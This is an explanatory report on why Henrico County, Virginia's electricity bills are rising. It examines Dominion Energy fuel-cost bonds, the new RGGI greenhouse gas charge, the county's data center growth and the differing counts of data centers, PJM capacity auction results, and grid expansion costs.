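Besides adding interest, the bonds have the drawback that a new shortfall can arrive before customers have repaid the last one. Households are still repaying the bonds the SCC approved in 2023. The SCC required that first issue to lower customers' bills and cost them less overall than other ways of paying, according to its *Dominion Energy Virginia Customers to Receive Rate Relief from First-of-Its-Kind Financing*. Customers will now pay for two sets of bonds at once. Myers called this kind of borrowing "untenable" as a regular practice. VEPGA's approach should leave Henrico with no fuel debt from 2026 once the contract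 ends.

News reports and official documents give several different amounts for the household shortfall:

- **Over $1 billion** was Dominion's projection in May, before the fuel year had ended. It appears in WTVR's *Your power bill is expected to increase again* (2026).
- **$922 million** is the amount the SCC approved for the bonds, and the best figure for the shortfall from 2025–26.
- **$1 billion**, the figure Locke used when the SCC approved the plan, is a rounded version. Adding the older $65.8 million to the bonds gives $988 million, which also rounds to $1 billion, but the bonds do not cover that part.
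- **$1.2 billion** is what Burr and Lord told VEPGA's members in July that Dominion had proposed to finance. They do not explain the number, and it is about 30% more than the SCC approved.

The last figure is also easy to confuse with the nearly $1.2 billion that Dominion wants for a different purpose.

### The new greenhouse gas charge

That request was still before the SCC in November 2026. It would let Dominion recover what it spends on the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, or RGGI. States in RGGI cap carbon dioxide emissions from fossil-fuel power plants and lower the cap over time. Plant owners must buy an allowance at quarterly auctions for each ton their plants emit.

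Virginia took part from 2021 to 2023, left under Governor Glenn Youngkin, and returned in July 2026 under a law signed by his successor, Abigail Spanberger. When the state first joined, allowances cost less than $8, and the average household paid Dominion $2.39 a month for them, according to Cardinal News (2026). By June 2026 the auction price had reached $35, up from $19.63 a year earlier.

Dominion is asking for $1,179,089,492. Heckt (2026) reported in *Dominion asks SCC to recoup RGGI costs from customers* that this would cover 20 months of allowances, from July 2026 through February 2028, but billing would not start until March 2027. Collecting the full amount in the first 12 months would add about $13 a month to an average household's bill. Spreading the first eight months' costs over two years would reduce that to about $10, though environmental groups told the SCC that financing could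 add as much as $17 million. The SCC has until February 5, 2027 to decide.

None of this money would repay the fuel shortfall. The SCC had already decided that case when *Dominion seeks another rate hike as lawmakers hold energy town hall* (Locke, 2026) reported in November that Dominion was seeking another increase in monthly bills.

Data centers would pay the same RGGI charge per kilowatt-hour as every other class of customer, according to Haner's *RGGI Will Cost Typical Dominion Customer $13 More Per Month*. A large data center would pay far more in total than a household because it uses far more electricity. Haner opposes the program and gets two numbers wrong. The request is for $1.18 billion, not $1.8 billion, and $13 per 1,000 kilowatt-hours is 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, not 13 cents.

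Burr and Lord give no amount for the RGGI rider that VEPGA's members will pay. If it matched the 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in Dominion's request, a school that uses 2 million kilowatt-hours a year would pay $26,000 more. If Henrico had been paying an average of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, its $20 million would have bought about 167 million kilowatt-hours, and the rider would add about $2.2 million a year to the county's bill. Two-fifths of a rider that collects 20 months of costs in 12 would cover past months, so the rider could fall after the first year if allowance prices held steady.

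The state budget directs 45% of Virginia's RGGI revenue to bill credits for residential, small business and church customers, and energy officials expect the credits to offset almost all of the charge. Heckt's account of the credits does not mention local governments or schools. Unless VEPGA obtains similar relief for them or the legislature grants it, Henrico would have to pay its share in full.

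The program could also raise the fuel charge. Virginia's gas and coal plants cost more to run when they have to buy allowances, so Dominion may run them less and buy more electricity from states outside the program. Dominion suggested in its fuel case that the return to RGGI would add to its need for purchased power. Henrico would pay for those purchases through the fuel charge, in addition to paying the rider.

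## Data centers in Virginia and in Henrico County

Dominion's chief executive, Bob Blue, said in October 2025 that data centers buy more than a quarter of the electricity the company sells in Virginia (S&P Global, 2025). Dominion has signed contracts with data center developers for far more power than it expects them to use, and many of the large numbers in the news come from those contracts.

### Why data centers run day and night

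The computers in a data center, called servers, handle web traffic, card payments, stored files and AI models at all hours. They turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so the building also needs cooling equipment that runs around the clock.

Utilities measure how steadily a customer uses electricity with the load factor, which is average use divided by highest use. Stan Blackwell, who directs Dominion's data center practice, put the load factor of Dominion's data centers at about 90% in *Data Center Forecasting* (2025). An office building that uses 200 kilowatts for 180 hours a month and none the rest of the time has a load factor of 25%.

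People often overlook this difference when they compare data centers with homes. SWVA Today reported that Virginia's data centers use 3,583 megawatts, enough for nearly 896,000 homes. That works out to 4 kilowatts per home, but a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month averages only about 1.4 kilowatts. Over a month, data centers with a peak of 3,583 megawatts and a load factor of 90% use as much electricity as 2.3 million such households.

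Because data centers run steadily, they make up a larger share of Dominion's sales than of its peak demand. In a letter to PJM, Blackwell (2026) put their contribution to the 2025 peak at 4,000 megawatts. *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (JoJack, 2026) gives the utility's record demand, set in January 2025, as 24,678 megawatts. Data centers therefore account for roughly a sixth of the peak. Fuel costs depend on electricity use throughout the year, while capacity costs depend mainly on the peak, so data centers may affect the two differently.

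### Why Virginia has so many

Northern Virginia had a head start in networking. It hosted an early node of ARPANET, the government network that preceded the internet, according to *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. In 1992 two companies opened MAE-East, the first internet exchange, in an office building in Tysons Corner. An exchange lets separate networks pass traffic directly to each other. About half of all internet traffic in the early 1990s reportedly went through MAE-East, according to DatacenterDynamics' *The future of Virginia post Loudoun*. MAE-East later moved to Ashburn, in Loudoun County.

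Companies that needed fast connections built nearby. Their business justified more fiber-optic cable, which reduced delays and attracted still more companies. The Richmond Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank, cites Visa, whose Loudoun data center processes many thousands of transactions per second. A short delay matters a great deal for that work but very little for some other kinds of computing.

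The state added a financial incentive in 2008 by exempting computer equipment from sales tax. It expanded the exemption in 2010, after Apple chose North Carolina for a $1 billion data center. The exemption is valuable because operators replace their servers regularly and would otherwise pay the tax each time. It saved them $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the Belfer Center, and runs through 2035.

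Low electricity prices, reliable service, a mild climate and quick permits from counties such as Loudoun and Prince William also helped. 404 Media credited Henrico's growth to its open land and proximity to Washington.

(One popular statistic needs caution. VEDP's *How Virginia Became the Data Center Capital of the World*, from the state agency that recruits businesses, gives Virginia a 70% share of internet traffic. The Belfer Center repeats the number but attributes it only to "some estimates".)

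### Why the counts differ

Reports in 2026 put the number of data centers in Virginia at "400-plus", 451 or 570, and the Belfer Center puts it at nearly 600. The figure of 451 has the clearest origin, because JoJack traced it to testimony in 2025 in which Blackwell also gave the figure of 3,583 megawatts. Both figures are for 2024. SWVA Today used them for the data centers "now running" and the power they "currently use", although Dominion's own forecast of power use for 2026 is about a third higher.

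The totals differ partly because sources count different things as one data center. At White Oak Technology Park in eastern Henrico, the data center company QTS has a campus of many buildings. Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 1* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory, counts five of them as one data center. The Federal Permitting Dashboard, a government website that tracks permits for large projects, lists 13 QTS data centers at the park, some of which are still under construction or in development. A count based on state air permits could give another total, because one permit can cover the generators for several buildings, and a company may obtain it before building anything.

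Other counts cover only some sizes or places. VEDP's figure of more than 100 for Northern Virginia includes only hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that serve companies such as Amazon and Google. NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’* reports more than 300 in one part of the region and about 200 more planned, which would raise the total by about two-thirds.

The figure of 37 data centers covers all of Henrico, while "at least 16" covers only the eastern corridor, so the two are compatible. QTS's 13 would make up most of those 16 if both counts defined a data center the same way. Henrico Citizen's *Henrico residents voice concerns about data centers, Flock cameras at supervisors’ meeting* reported in August that only some of the 37 are hyperscale. The 37 do not include the 17 that QTS plans to add.

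Even an exact count of data centers would be a poor guide to electricity use. The state's 451 data centers averaged about 8 megawatts each in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the five buildings at White Oak can supply 238 megawatts to their computers, or about 48 megawatts each. One more building of that size may add as much demand as six average data centers.

### How much power data centers have signed up for

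Megawatts are more informative, as long as it is clear whether a data center is using the power, has reserved it or has only asked about it. Blackwell's letter describes three contracts that a developer signs with Dominion in turn:

1. **Engineering letter of authorization.** The developer, which must already control a site, pays a $250,000 deposit. Dominion spends 9 to 12 months working out what equipment the site needs, what it would cost and when service could start. The developer can then drop the project.
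2. **Construction letter of authorization.** Dominion reserves the power. The developer places deposits on equipment that takes a long time to arrive, and must reimburse Dominion's spending if it cancels.
3. **Electric service agreement.** This sets the amount of power the customer may use and the collateral it must provide. Dominion will not install a meter without it.

In July 2025, the contracts covered 47,000 megawatts, including 30,100 in engineering letters, which Dominion does not treat as firm commitments. By October 30, 2026, the total had reached 54,900 megawatts, with over 12,000 under electric service agreements, according to a report on the company's earnings call (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*).

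The larger figure of 70,000 megawatts, from a February 2026 filing, covers requests by data centers and other large customers to connect to the grid. Only about 25,000 megawatts of it had a projected connection date, by the end of 2031. (JoJack's article gives the total as 70,000 megawatts "per day", but a megawatt is already a rate of use.)

Dominion has several reasons to expect less demand than the contracts allow. Several developers that rent space to other companies may reserve power for the same tenant, which only one of them will win. Developers also want the equipment in place before they need it. According to Blackwell, large cloud companies typically take three to five years to reach their full demand, and landlords take five to seven. The Belfer Center adds that some developers submit the same project to several utilities while they look for a site.

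The company therefore bases its forecast on meter readings that go back to 2013. It has 54 data center customers, and seven of them accounted for 72% of demand in 2025. Its analysts model each of those seven separately and the rest as a group, then add the results to get a high forecast. They get the low forecast by extending the trend for the whole industry. They average the two to get the official forecast and check it against signed contracts.

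| Dominion's data centers | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Metered demand, 2013 | 462 |
| Metered demand, 2024 | 3,584 |
| Forecast demand, 2026 | 4,753 |
| Forecast demand, 2030 | 6,992 |
| Forecast demand, 2046 | 17,596 |
| Electric service agreements, October 2026 | Over 12,000 |
| All three kinds of contract, October 2026 | 54,900 |

Data center demand rose by about 400 megawatts in each of 2023 and 2024, and Dominion expects it to rise by 540 to 700 megawatts every year until 2046. The percentage growth rate would slow, from the 20% a year that Utility Dive reported for the past decade to about 12% a year through 2030 and 6% after that. The growth would still raise Dominion's total demand, which the company expects to increase by 5.4% a year over the next ten years.

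The forecast has changed much less than the contract total. Dominion Energy Virginia's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast* (2025) ends at 17,596 megawatts, slightly below the previous year's 17,970, although contracts had grown from about 40,000 to 47,000 megawatts. Dominion earns a profit on what it builds, so it benefits from a high forecast, but this one is less than half of the contracted total. A bigger weakness is that the method extends a decade of uninterrupted growth, so it would be slow to show a slump in the industry or a sudden jump in the power each building needs.

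Dominion's latest long-term plan projects that electric bills in Virginia could rise by more than $100 over 20 years as data center demand grows (Locke, 2026, *Data center demand surges*). Other customers could pay still more if Dominion builds plants and lines for data centers that never open.

### How much of the demand is AI

Dominion's published figures do not separate AI from other computing, but the dates give a rough idea of AI's share. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Dominion's data center customers were already using 2,767 megawatts that year, 77% of what they used in 2024. Most of the 2024 demand therefore predates the boom in AI chatbots. AI may account for much of the growth since then, and operators can convert older buildings to AI without increasing the number of data centers.

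QTS appears to have done this in Henrico. According to Epoch AI, work to refit two existing buildings at White Oak had begun by November 2023. The first was running AI computers by January 2024 and the second by June. Three new buildings followed in 2025. In less than two years the site went from no AI computing to an estimated 238 megawatts, equivalent to about 243,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Epoch AI compiled this timeline from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, and it does not know who owns the chips. Full parking lots and what may be vapor above the cooling towers are reasonable signs that a building is in use, but they cannot show what its computers are doing. The 238 megawatts is an estimate of how much power the site can supply, and the site could be using less.

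Even so, the site uses much more electricity than the county government. At 90% of 238 megawatts, the five buildings would use about 1.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, not counting cooling. That is more than ten times the rough estimate of 167 million for all the county's offices and schools.

### From a chip factory to 17 more buildings

QTS's campus began in a former Qimonda memory-chip factory. Qimonda filed for bankruptcy in 2009, closed the Henrico plant and laid off 1,500 workers. QTS bought the property for $12 million. According to Data Center Frontier's *Thinking Hyperscale*, the plant came with cooling towers, chillers and a 110-megawatt substation, all of which a data center could use. Meta built a data center in the county in 2017, according to 404 Media.

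The county encouraged the industry. Its economic development authority sold QTS land for about $18 million, and the company began a 240-megawatt expansion there, according to Bisnow's *QTS Adding 1.5M SF To Virginia Data Center Campus Amid Expansion Push*. The campus also gained an internet exchange, DE-CIX Richmond. County supervisor Tyrone Nelson, whose Varina District includes White Oak, praised the exchange's speed and reliability in an announcement carried by JSA, a public relations firm.

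In May 2024 the supervisors rezoned 622 acres next to the park for light industry (Virginia Business, 2024). Residents had asked the developer, Hourigan, to use renewable energy, and Nelson said that at least half the board shared their concerns. Hourigan's representatives replied that they could not feasibly commit to buying a specific kind of alternative energy, according to Henrico Citizen's *Henrico supervisors approve rezoning for potential data center complex in Sandston*. When residents objected to losing farmland, the county's planning director, Joe Emerson, answered that the county's existing plan did not include farming there in the long term.

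QTS now owns the site, and in May 2026 it was preparing to build there and on another large tract nearby. Together the two campuses would add 1,100 acres and 17 buildings with nearly 8 million square feet, according to WTVR's *Company looks to add 17 data center buildings to Henrico hub* (2026). QTS had already built more than 3 million square feet at White Oak. 404 Media reported that plans for new data centers in the county cover hundreds of acres of Civil War battlefields.

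These accounts give the floor area of the 17 buildings but not how much power they would need. As a rough guide, QTS's earlier expansion had 240 megawatts for 1.5 million square feet. At that ratio, 8 million square feet would need about 1,300 megawatts. The planned generators suggest a lower number. County officials said the new buildings could have more than 300 generators. If each supplied 2.5 megawatts, like the first ones QTS installed at White Oak, 300 would supply 750 megawatts. Either amount would be large compared with the 4,149 megawatts Dominion forecast for all its data centers in 2025, though the buildings would take years to reach it.

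The emergency generators burn diesel. When the grid fails, batteries keep the servers running until the generators start. Virginia DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, issued new guidance on pollution controls and testing for data center generators that took effect on April 9, 2026. County representatives told residents that future generators would have to meet the stricter "Tier Four" emissions standard starting in July.

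A large cluster of data centers can also disturb the grid by disconnecting all at once. In July 2024, a group of them in Fairfax County went offline almost simultaneously, cutting demand by about 1,500 megawatts within minutes, according to the Belfer Center. Grid operators had to reduce generation quickly to prevent blackouts.

### What the county can and cannot control

Henrico tightened its data center rules in 2025. In early May the supervisors considered restricting large data centers to the area around White Oak. On May 15 they put off a decision after more than three hours of comments and debate, according to WTVR's *Henrico County delays decision on data center regulations amid community debate* (2025). In June they voted unanimously to require individual approval for future hyperscale proposals, the Henrico Citizen reported. Loudoun County was making a similar change, and Fairfax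 County had tightened its rules in September 2024.

Henrico County's *Data Center Comprehensive Plan Amendment* (2025), adopted on June 10, sets guidelines for officials reviewing data center proposals. A data center should stand at least 500 feet from the property line of any neighboring homes, behind a planted buffer at least 100 feet deep. The developer should screen the equipment from view and submit one noise study before the county approves the site plan and another before the building opens. The supervisors can weigh these guidelines against other considerations.

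Henrico County's policies do little about electricity. The county encourages outside utilities to provide adequate service before or alongside new development, and it will consider efficiency requirements and solar power. It has no authority over what Dominion charges a data center or how the utility divides its costs.

The rule also came too late for the projects that residents were protesting in 2026. At a meeting in Varina that May, Nelson said the board had approved many of them years earlier, before there was much opposition, and that officials could do little to stop them. WTVR's *Henrico residents push back on data center expansion* (2026) also reported that he now opposed any beyond those already approved, quoting him as saying, "I don't want to see any more new data centers."

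A new hyperscale data center would still need the board's individual approval under the 2045 HenricoNext Comprehensive Plan, which the supervisors unanimously adopted on July 28, 2026, after five years of work by planning staff. An earlier draft would have limited housing density in new development to one home per five acres across about half of Varina's land east of Interstate 295. After landowners objected, the board allowed one home per acre and dropped a proposed farming zone with the same five-acre limit, according to Henrico Citizen's *Henrico supervisors approve new Comprehensive Plan without Lakeside redesign*. Henrico County's *Board of Supervisors meeting recap* (2026) mentions no new restriction on data centers. The board also ordered a study of major pollution sources and the communities they affect, due within 12 months after a consultant is hired.

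### The arguments for and against

At the May meeting, residents raised concerns about diesel fumes, noise, truck traffic, light at night and the water needed for cooling, and asked what would happen to their power bills. Water became a bigger issue later in the year. In July, some speakers objected that the 2045 plan had no water conservation strategy, and the county manager, Vithoulkas, promised a separate utilities plan within 9 to 12 months. By November, Central Virginians were urging Henrico leaders, "Don't give water to data centers", according to a Henrico Citizen headline.

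Data centers appeal to the county mainly because of their tax revenue, which also helps pay its electricity bill. Developers argue that the projects benefit the wider economy too. Mark Hourigan, chief executive of the company that took White Oak II through its rezoning, called the project "a fabulous opportunity for Henrico County" and said it would drive the region forward.

QTS also says, in a statement on the Federal Permitting Dashboard, that its data centers do not increase local utility bills because the company pays for all the energy they need. Even if it does pay for all of that energy, its demand can still raise the fuel charge that everyone pays.

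Moving a project to the next county would not prevent that. On November 10, 2026, hundreds of people from Henrico and neighboring Goochland filled a high school to discuss a possible Google data center in Goochland (Jones, 2026, *Goochland, Henrico residents pack meeting over potential Google data center*). Henrico's supervisors have no vote on that site, but it would draw power from the same regional grid as Henrico's schools.

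## The regional market for generating capacity

Data centers' effect is easier to measure in the price of capacity than in the price of fuel. PJM's independent market monitor estimates that they account for 38% to 64% of the cost of each of the last four capacity auctions. Yet little of that cost is identifiable in Henrico's 2026 increase. The only capacity charge VEPGA has itemized is $12 million for all its members, who will not start paying it until July 1, 2027.

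### How the auction works

PJM pays power plants to commit to being available during a future year, which runs from June to May. It sets the price in a base residual auction. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, describes the process. This section uses the July 2026 auction as its example, with figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

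PJM starts with a forecast of peak demand. Its models use data on past demand, weather, the economy and the appliances people own, and utilities report any large new customers that the models would not capture. Most of the expected data center demand enters the forecast through those reports. For 2028–29, the forecast peak is about 166,000 megawatts.

(PJM has since tightened this step. A new customer of 50 megawatts or more counts as firm demand only if it has made a financial commitment and has an agreement for service, construction or long-term supply. Dominion's engineering letters, which developers can abandon, would probably not qualify.)

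PJM then adds a reserve for extreme weather and plant breakdowns. It simulates 40,300 years of operation to find the margin that would leave the grid short of power on only one day in ten years. The margin for 2028–29 was 20%, which brings the total to about 199,000 megawatts of plants.

Every plant is sometimes unavailable, so PJM gives each one credit for only part of its capacity. For 2027–28, an eight-hour battery that could deliver 100 megawatts counted as 70. The 199,000 megawatts became a requirement of 156,013 megawatts of this accredited capacity.

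Some utilities arrange their own capacity outside the auction, and they covered 10,864 megawatts of the requirement. PJM sought the rest from plant owners, who each state the price they would accept for the commitment. Nearly all existing plants must take part. PJM limits the prices their owners can ask because it could not meet its needs without the largest suppliers.

PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price. It uses a demand curve to set the price it will pay for a given amount of capacity. On the standard curve, the price is at its maximum when supply is 99% of the requirement or less, then falls to half the maximum at 101.5% and to zero at 106%. A change of a few percent in supply or demand can therefore change the price substantially.

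In July 2026, the accepted offers and the capacity that utilities had arranged for themselves came to 95.6% of the requirement, so the price rose to the temporary cap of $325 per megawatt-day. A megawatt-day is one megawatt of accredited capacity kept available for one day. At the capped price, a megawatt costs $118,625 for a year, compared with $10,556 at the 2024–25 price of $28.92 per megawatt-day.

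A school that draws 500 kilowatts at the time of PJM's peak would require about 470 kilowatts of accredited capacity. That would cost about $56,000 a year at $325 per megawatt-day and about $5,000 at $28.92. VEPGA's members do not pay the auction price directly, so the real effect on a Henrico school is smaller.

The cap resulted from a complaint that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed in December 2024. PJM agreed with him on a maximum of about $325 and a minimum of about $175 for two auctions. In April 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, extended both limits to two more auctions, PJM Inside Lines reported.

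### Auction results from 2024 to 2026

Capacity cost more than nine times as much in the July 2024 auction as in the one before it, and the price reached the cap in each of the next three. The total in the table is the capacity PJM bought multiplied by the price. Customers together pay less than this total because some utilities own plants or have separate contracts with suppliers.

| Auction | Year covered | Price per megawatt-day | Total | Supply against the requirement |
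|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous auction | 2024–25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | Above |
| July 2024 | 2025–26 | $269.92 (Dominion zone: $444.26) | $14.7 billion | Above |
| July 2025 | 2026–27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | About equal |
| December 2025 | 2027–28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 6,517 megawatts short |
| July 2026 | 2028–29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 6,831 megawatts short |

Dominion's zone had a separate price in PJM's July 2024 capacity auction. PJM divides its territory into zones, and a zone's price can rise above the regional price when power lines cannot bring in enough cheaper capacity. PJM modeled Dominion's zone separately in that auction, but published accounts disagree about the result. Clean Power Press gives a price of $444.26 for the zone but assigns it to the July 2025 auction, for which PJM reported a single regional price. Lahvis and colleagues put every zone at $269.92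 for 2025–26 in a footnote.

The total cost of PJM's July 2024 auction supports the higher price for Dominion. If every zone had paid $269.92, the capacity would have cost $13.4 billion, but PJM reported $14.7 billion. A price of $444.26 on about 21,000 megawatts, roughly what Dominion's zone supplied in the 2026 auction, would account for the difference.

The cap has since hidden any price difference between Dominion's zone and the rest of PJM. In PJM's simulation of the December 2025 auction without a cap, the price was $542.83 in Dominion's zone and $529.80 elsewhere.

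The shortfall of 6,831 megawatts, which news reports round to 6.8 gigawatts, does not mean that PJM expects blackouts in 2028. It means that PJM has secured a reserve of 14.7% instead of 20%, so a heat wave or a group of breakdowns is more likely to leave the grid short. The December 2025 auction was the first to miss the requirement since the auctions began in 2007, by PJM's count. (The market monitor counts the July 2025 auction as 209 megawatts short. PJM (2025) also first reported the December shortfall as 6,623 megawatts, before revising it to 6,517.)

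### How much of the cost comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, estimates the effect of data centers by rerunning each auction without them. It removes existing and expected data centers from the peak forecast, leaves everything else unchanged and compares the resulting cost with the actual cost. The American Public Power Association described the first of these reruns as part of a series of sensitivity analyses, which test how much an outcome depends on particular inputs.

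The table combines estimates from three Monitoring Analytics reports. Estimates for the July 2024 auction come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2025), and those for the two auctions in 2025 come from the *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The rest come from the July 2026 edition of the *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

| Auction | Data centers in the forecast | Cost they added | Share of total | Cost without them |
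|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 7,927 megawatts | $9.3 billion | 64% | $5.4 billion |
| July 2025 | 11,993 megawatts | $7.3 billion | 45% | $8.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 17,071 megawatts | $6.5 billion | 40% | $9.9 billion |
| July 2026 | 21,470 megawatts | $6.3 billion | 38% | $10.1 billion |

Over the four auctions, data centers added $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total. Some reports give a higher percentage for the same estimate. Carrier Management (2026) reported that data centers had increased costs by more than 60%, a figure that compares the $6.3 billion they added to the cost of the July 2026 auction with the $10.1 billion it would have cost without them.

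The added cost fell even though forecast data center demand nearly tripled. This is in large part because, once the price reaches the cap, another data center adds to the shortage but cannot raise the price further. The cost without data centers also nearly doubled, so other pressures must have been growing at the same time.

Data centers pay for capacity too, so other customers bear only part of the $6.3 billion. Data centers make up about 13% of the forecast peak demand for 2028–29. If they paid 13% of the $16.4 billion, everyone else would pay about $14.3 billion, or $4.2 billion more than in an auction without data centers. This rough estimate assumes that all the expected data centers open. If some never do, the remaining customers will have to cover their share.

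The method treats data centers as the last customers to arrive, but removing an equal amount of demand from homes or factories would lower the price by a similar amount. Singling out data centers is still more reasonable, because theirs is the demand that is growing fast. About 16,400 of the 21,470 megawatts is growth beyond the data center demand already embedded in the forecast. The rerun also assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers in a region without data centers, although some might have closed plants if they had expected lower prices.

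Capacity is a fairly small part of the cost of power. The August edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the wholesale cost at $116.53 per megawatt-hour for the first seven months of 2026, including $19.34 for capacity. The total would have been $106.05 without data centers' effect on capacity prices, which raised it by about 10%. The cost of energy, meaning the electricity itself, rose by $24 per megawatt-hour from the year before, more than twice the increase for capacity.

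### Slow construction, retirements and auction rules

Companies have built few new power plants, even though high prices are supposed to encourage them to. In July 2025, the auction attracted nearly 2,700 megawatts of new and upgraded capacity, while the forecast of peak demand rose by more than 5,400 megawatts. A year later, new and upgraded plants supplied only 525 megawatts.

In its review of the December 2025 shortfall, PJM argued that its faster process for connecting plants to the grid cannot make up for the time that permits and construction take. The auction schedule also leaves less time than usual for this work, because PJM held the July 2026 auction only 23 months before the plants had to be ready, instead of the normal three years.

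Cost is another obstacle. Lahvis and colleagues note that a new gas plant can now cost as much as $3,000 per kilowatt, up from an estimated $1,100 in 2022. An auction guarantees the price for only one year, and developers do not know how many of the expected data centers will open or what rules later auctions will follow. Lahvis and colleagues conclude that high one-year prices are not enough to bring in the plants the region needs.

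Retirements had reduced supply before the price jumped. Generating capacity within PJM fell by a net total of about 12,600 megawatts, from 198,727 for 2021–22 to 186,134 for 2025–26. It has since risen to 193,379. Coal plants are still closing, which is the main reason they offered 3,541 fewer megawatts of accredited capacity in July 2026 than in December 2025.

PJM's own rules also affected the price. For 2025–26 it accredited plants more strictly, which reduced the capacity they could sell even though the plants themselves had not changed. RTO Insider's *PJM Market Monitor Releases Second Section of 2025/26 Capacity Auction Report* reports that the July 2024 auction also left out plants that PJM was paying to stay open for reliability, and that the monitor studied the effect of this separately. PJM began including those plants in the July 2025 auction, which added 1,637 megawatts, according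 to Langbein's *2026/2027 BRA Auction Results* (2025).

When the monitor criticized the rules for the 2024 auction, PJM (2024) replied that the monitor had ignored some of its own recent recommendations. The accreditation rules remain in dispute. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame errors in PJM's reliability model for $12 billion in unnecessary costs between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the grid and so benefits from doubts about PJM's.

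Other analysts blame the price cap. One, quoted by Utility Dive, warned of an "intervention doom loop" in which each attempt to hold prices down leads to another. PJM's simulation gives this argument little support in the short run. Without the limits, the July 2026 auction would have cost $13.3 billion more and secured only 77 more megawatts. But the simulation reuses the offers owners made in that auction, so it cannot show whether several years of higher prices would have led companies to build more.

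Supply problems and data centers can both contribute to a shortage, because it depends on both supply and demand. Removing all data centers from the forecast would have more than eliminated the July 2026 shortfall. Even then, the auction would have cost $10.1 billion, more than four times the $2.2 billion for 2024–25, when Dominion's zone was not buying through the auction.

### How capacity prices reach Henrico

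Dominion owns many power plants, which protects its customers from much of the increase in auction prices. It has to buy enough capacity for its customers' peak demand, but PJM also pays it for the capacity its plants provide. A higher price therefore raises Dominion's net cost mainly for the capacity it needs beyond what its plants provide.

Suppose a utility needs 1,000 megawatts of accredited capacity and owns 800. If the price rises from $28.92 to $329.17 per megawatt-day, the cost of the 200 megawatts it must buy rises from $2.1 million to $24 million a year. If the utility owned no plants, its annual cost would rise from $10.6 million to $120 million.

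Until June 2025, Dominion's zone used an alternative to the auction that let utilities arrange their own capacity. The zone joined the auction for 2025–26, just as prices jumped. Burr and Lord told VEPGA's members that the regional shortage was especially severe in Dominion's zone.

The two auctions in 2025 set capacity prices for June 2026 to May 2028, all but the last month of the current VEPGA contract. PJM published the results of the July 2026 auction on July 14, after Henrico's new rate had taken effect, so that auction's $325 price and 6.8-gigawatt shortfall cannot explain the county's 25% increase. Within the contract, they apply only to June 2028.

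Henrico would pay about 3.7% of the $12 million that Dominion added for purchased capacity, or about $450,000 a year from July 2027. The monitor estimates that data centers caused 40% of the total cost of the December 2025 auction. If they caused the same percentage of Henrico's increase, they would add about $180,000 a year to the county's bill. Their share could be larger, because the $12 million is an increase and data centers may have caused more of the recent increase than of the total cost. Even if they caused all of it, the $450,000 would be less than a tenth of the extra $5 million that Henrico began paying a year earlier.

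The base rates that took effect in July 2026 may already include other capacity costs. Dominion prepared its first proposal after the July 2025 auction, so it could have included the auction price in its request. Burr and Lord do not break down the $42 million base rate increase by cause or give the capacity cost included in the new rates. Henrico's share of the increase is about $1.6 million, but the portion that pays for capacity is unknown.

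Prices are unlikely to fall soon. PJM planned to hold its next auction in December 2026, with the cap still in place. In November, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reported that the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates wanted PJM to postpone the auction until data centers were out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

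The monitor wants data centers either to contract for their own new generation or to buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Its president, Joseph Bowring, argued in Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) that a separate auction was the only way for technology companies to keep the promise they made at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from higher prices. Under the plan, if a data center failed to open, the two parties to the contract would bear its costs, rather than other customers.

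PJM has proposed a different kind of extra auction to fill the shortfall. It told FERC that the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In Virginia, the SCC could protect households and businesses through the rates it sets for them, but those protections would not automatically cover Henrico's schools and offices. VEPGA would have to negotiate similar terms with Dominion for the contract that begins in July 2028.

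## Grid expansion and who pays for it

Dominion is spending billions on its own lines, substations and power plants, and its customers will repay that money over decades. Since November 2025, the State Corporation Commission (SCC) has made data centers responsible for more of the cost of the equipment they need, and the legislature has taxed their electricity. These measures mainly help customers whose rates the SCC sets. They do not apply automatically to Henrico's schools and offices, which may benefit only indirectly and probably not before 2028.

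### What Dominion is building

Transmission lines carry power at high voltage from plants to substations, which lower the voltage. Distribution lines then carry the power to most customers. A large data center often needs its own substation and a line connecting it to the transmission grid. Dominion's 2024 long-term plan listed 203 transmission projects in its grid connection pipeline, according to Royal Examiner. In 2026 the company asked the SCC to let it collect about $1.5 billion for transmission through a charge called Rider T1.

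Dominion's most expensive power plant is Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind, a group of 176 turbines off Virginia Beach that can generate about 2,600 megawatts. The company estimated the cost at $9.8 billion in 2021 and at more than $11 billion by late 2025. Closer to Henrico, it plans to open a 944-megawatt gas plant in Chesterfield County in 2029, at a cost of about $1.5 billion. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), which decided Dominion's rate case on November 25, also approved upgrades that raise the output of units at four existing plants.

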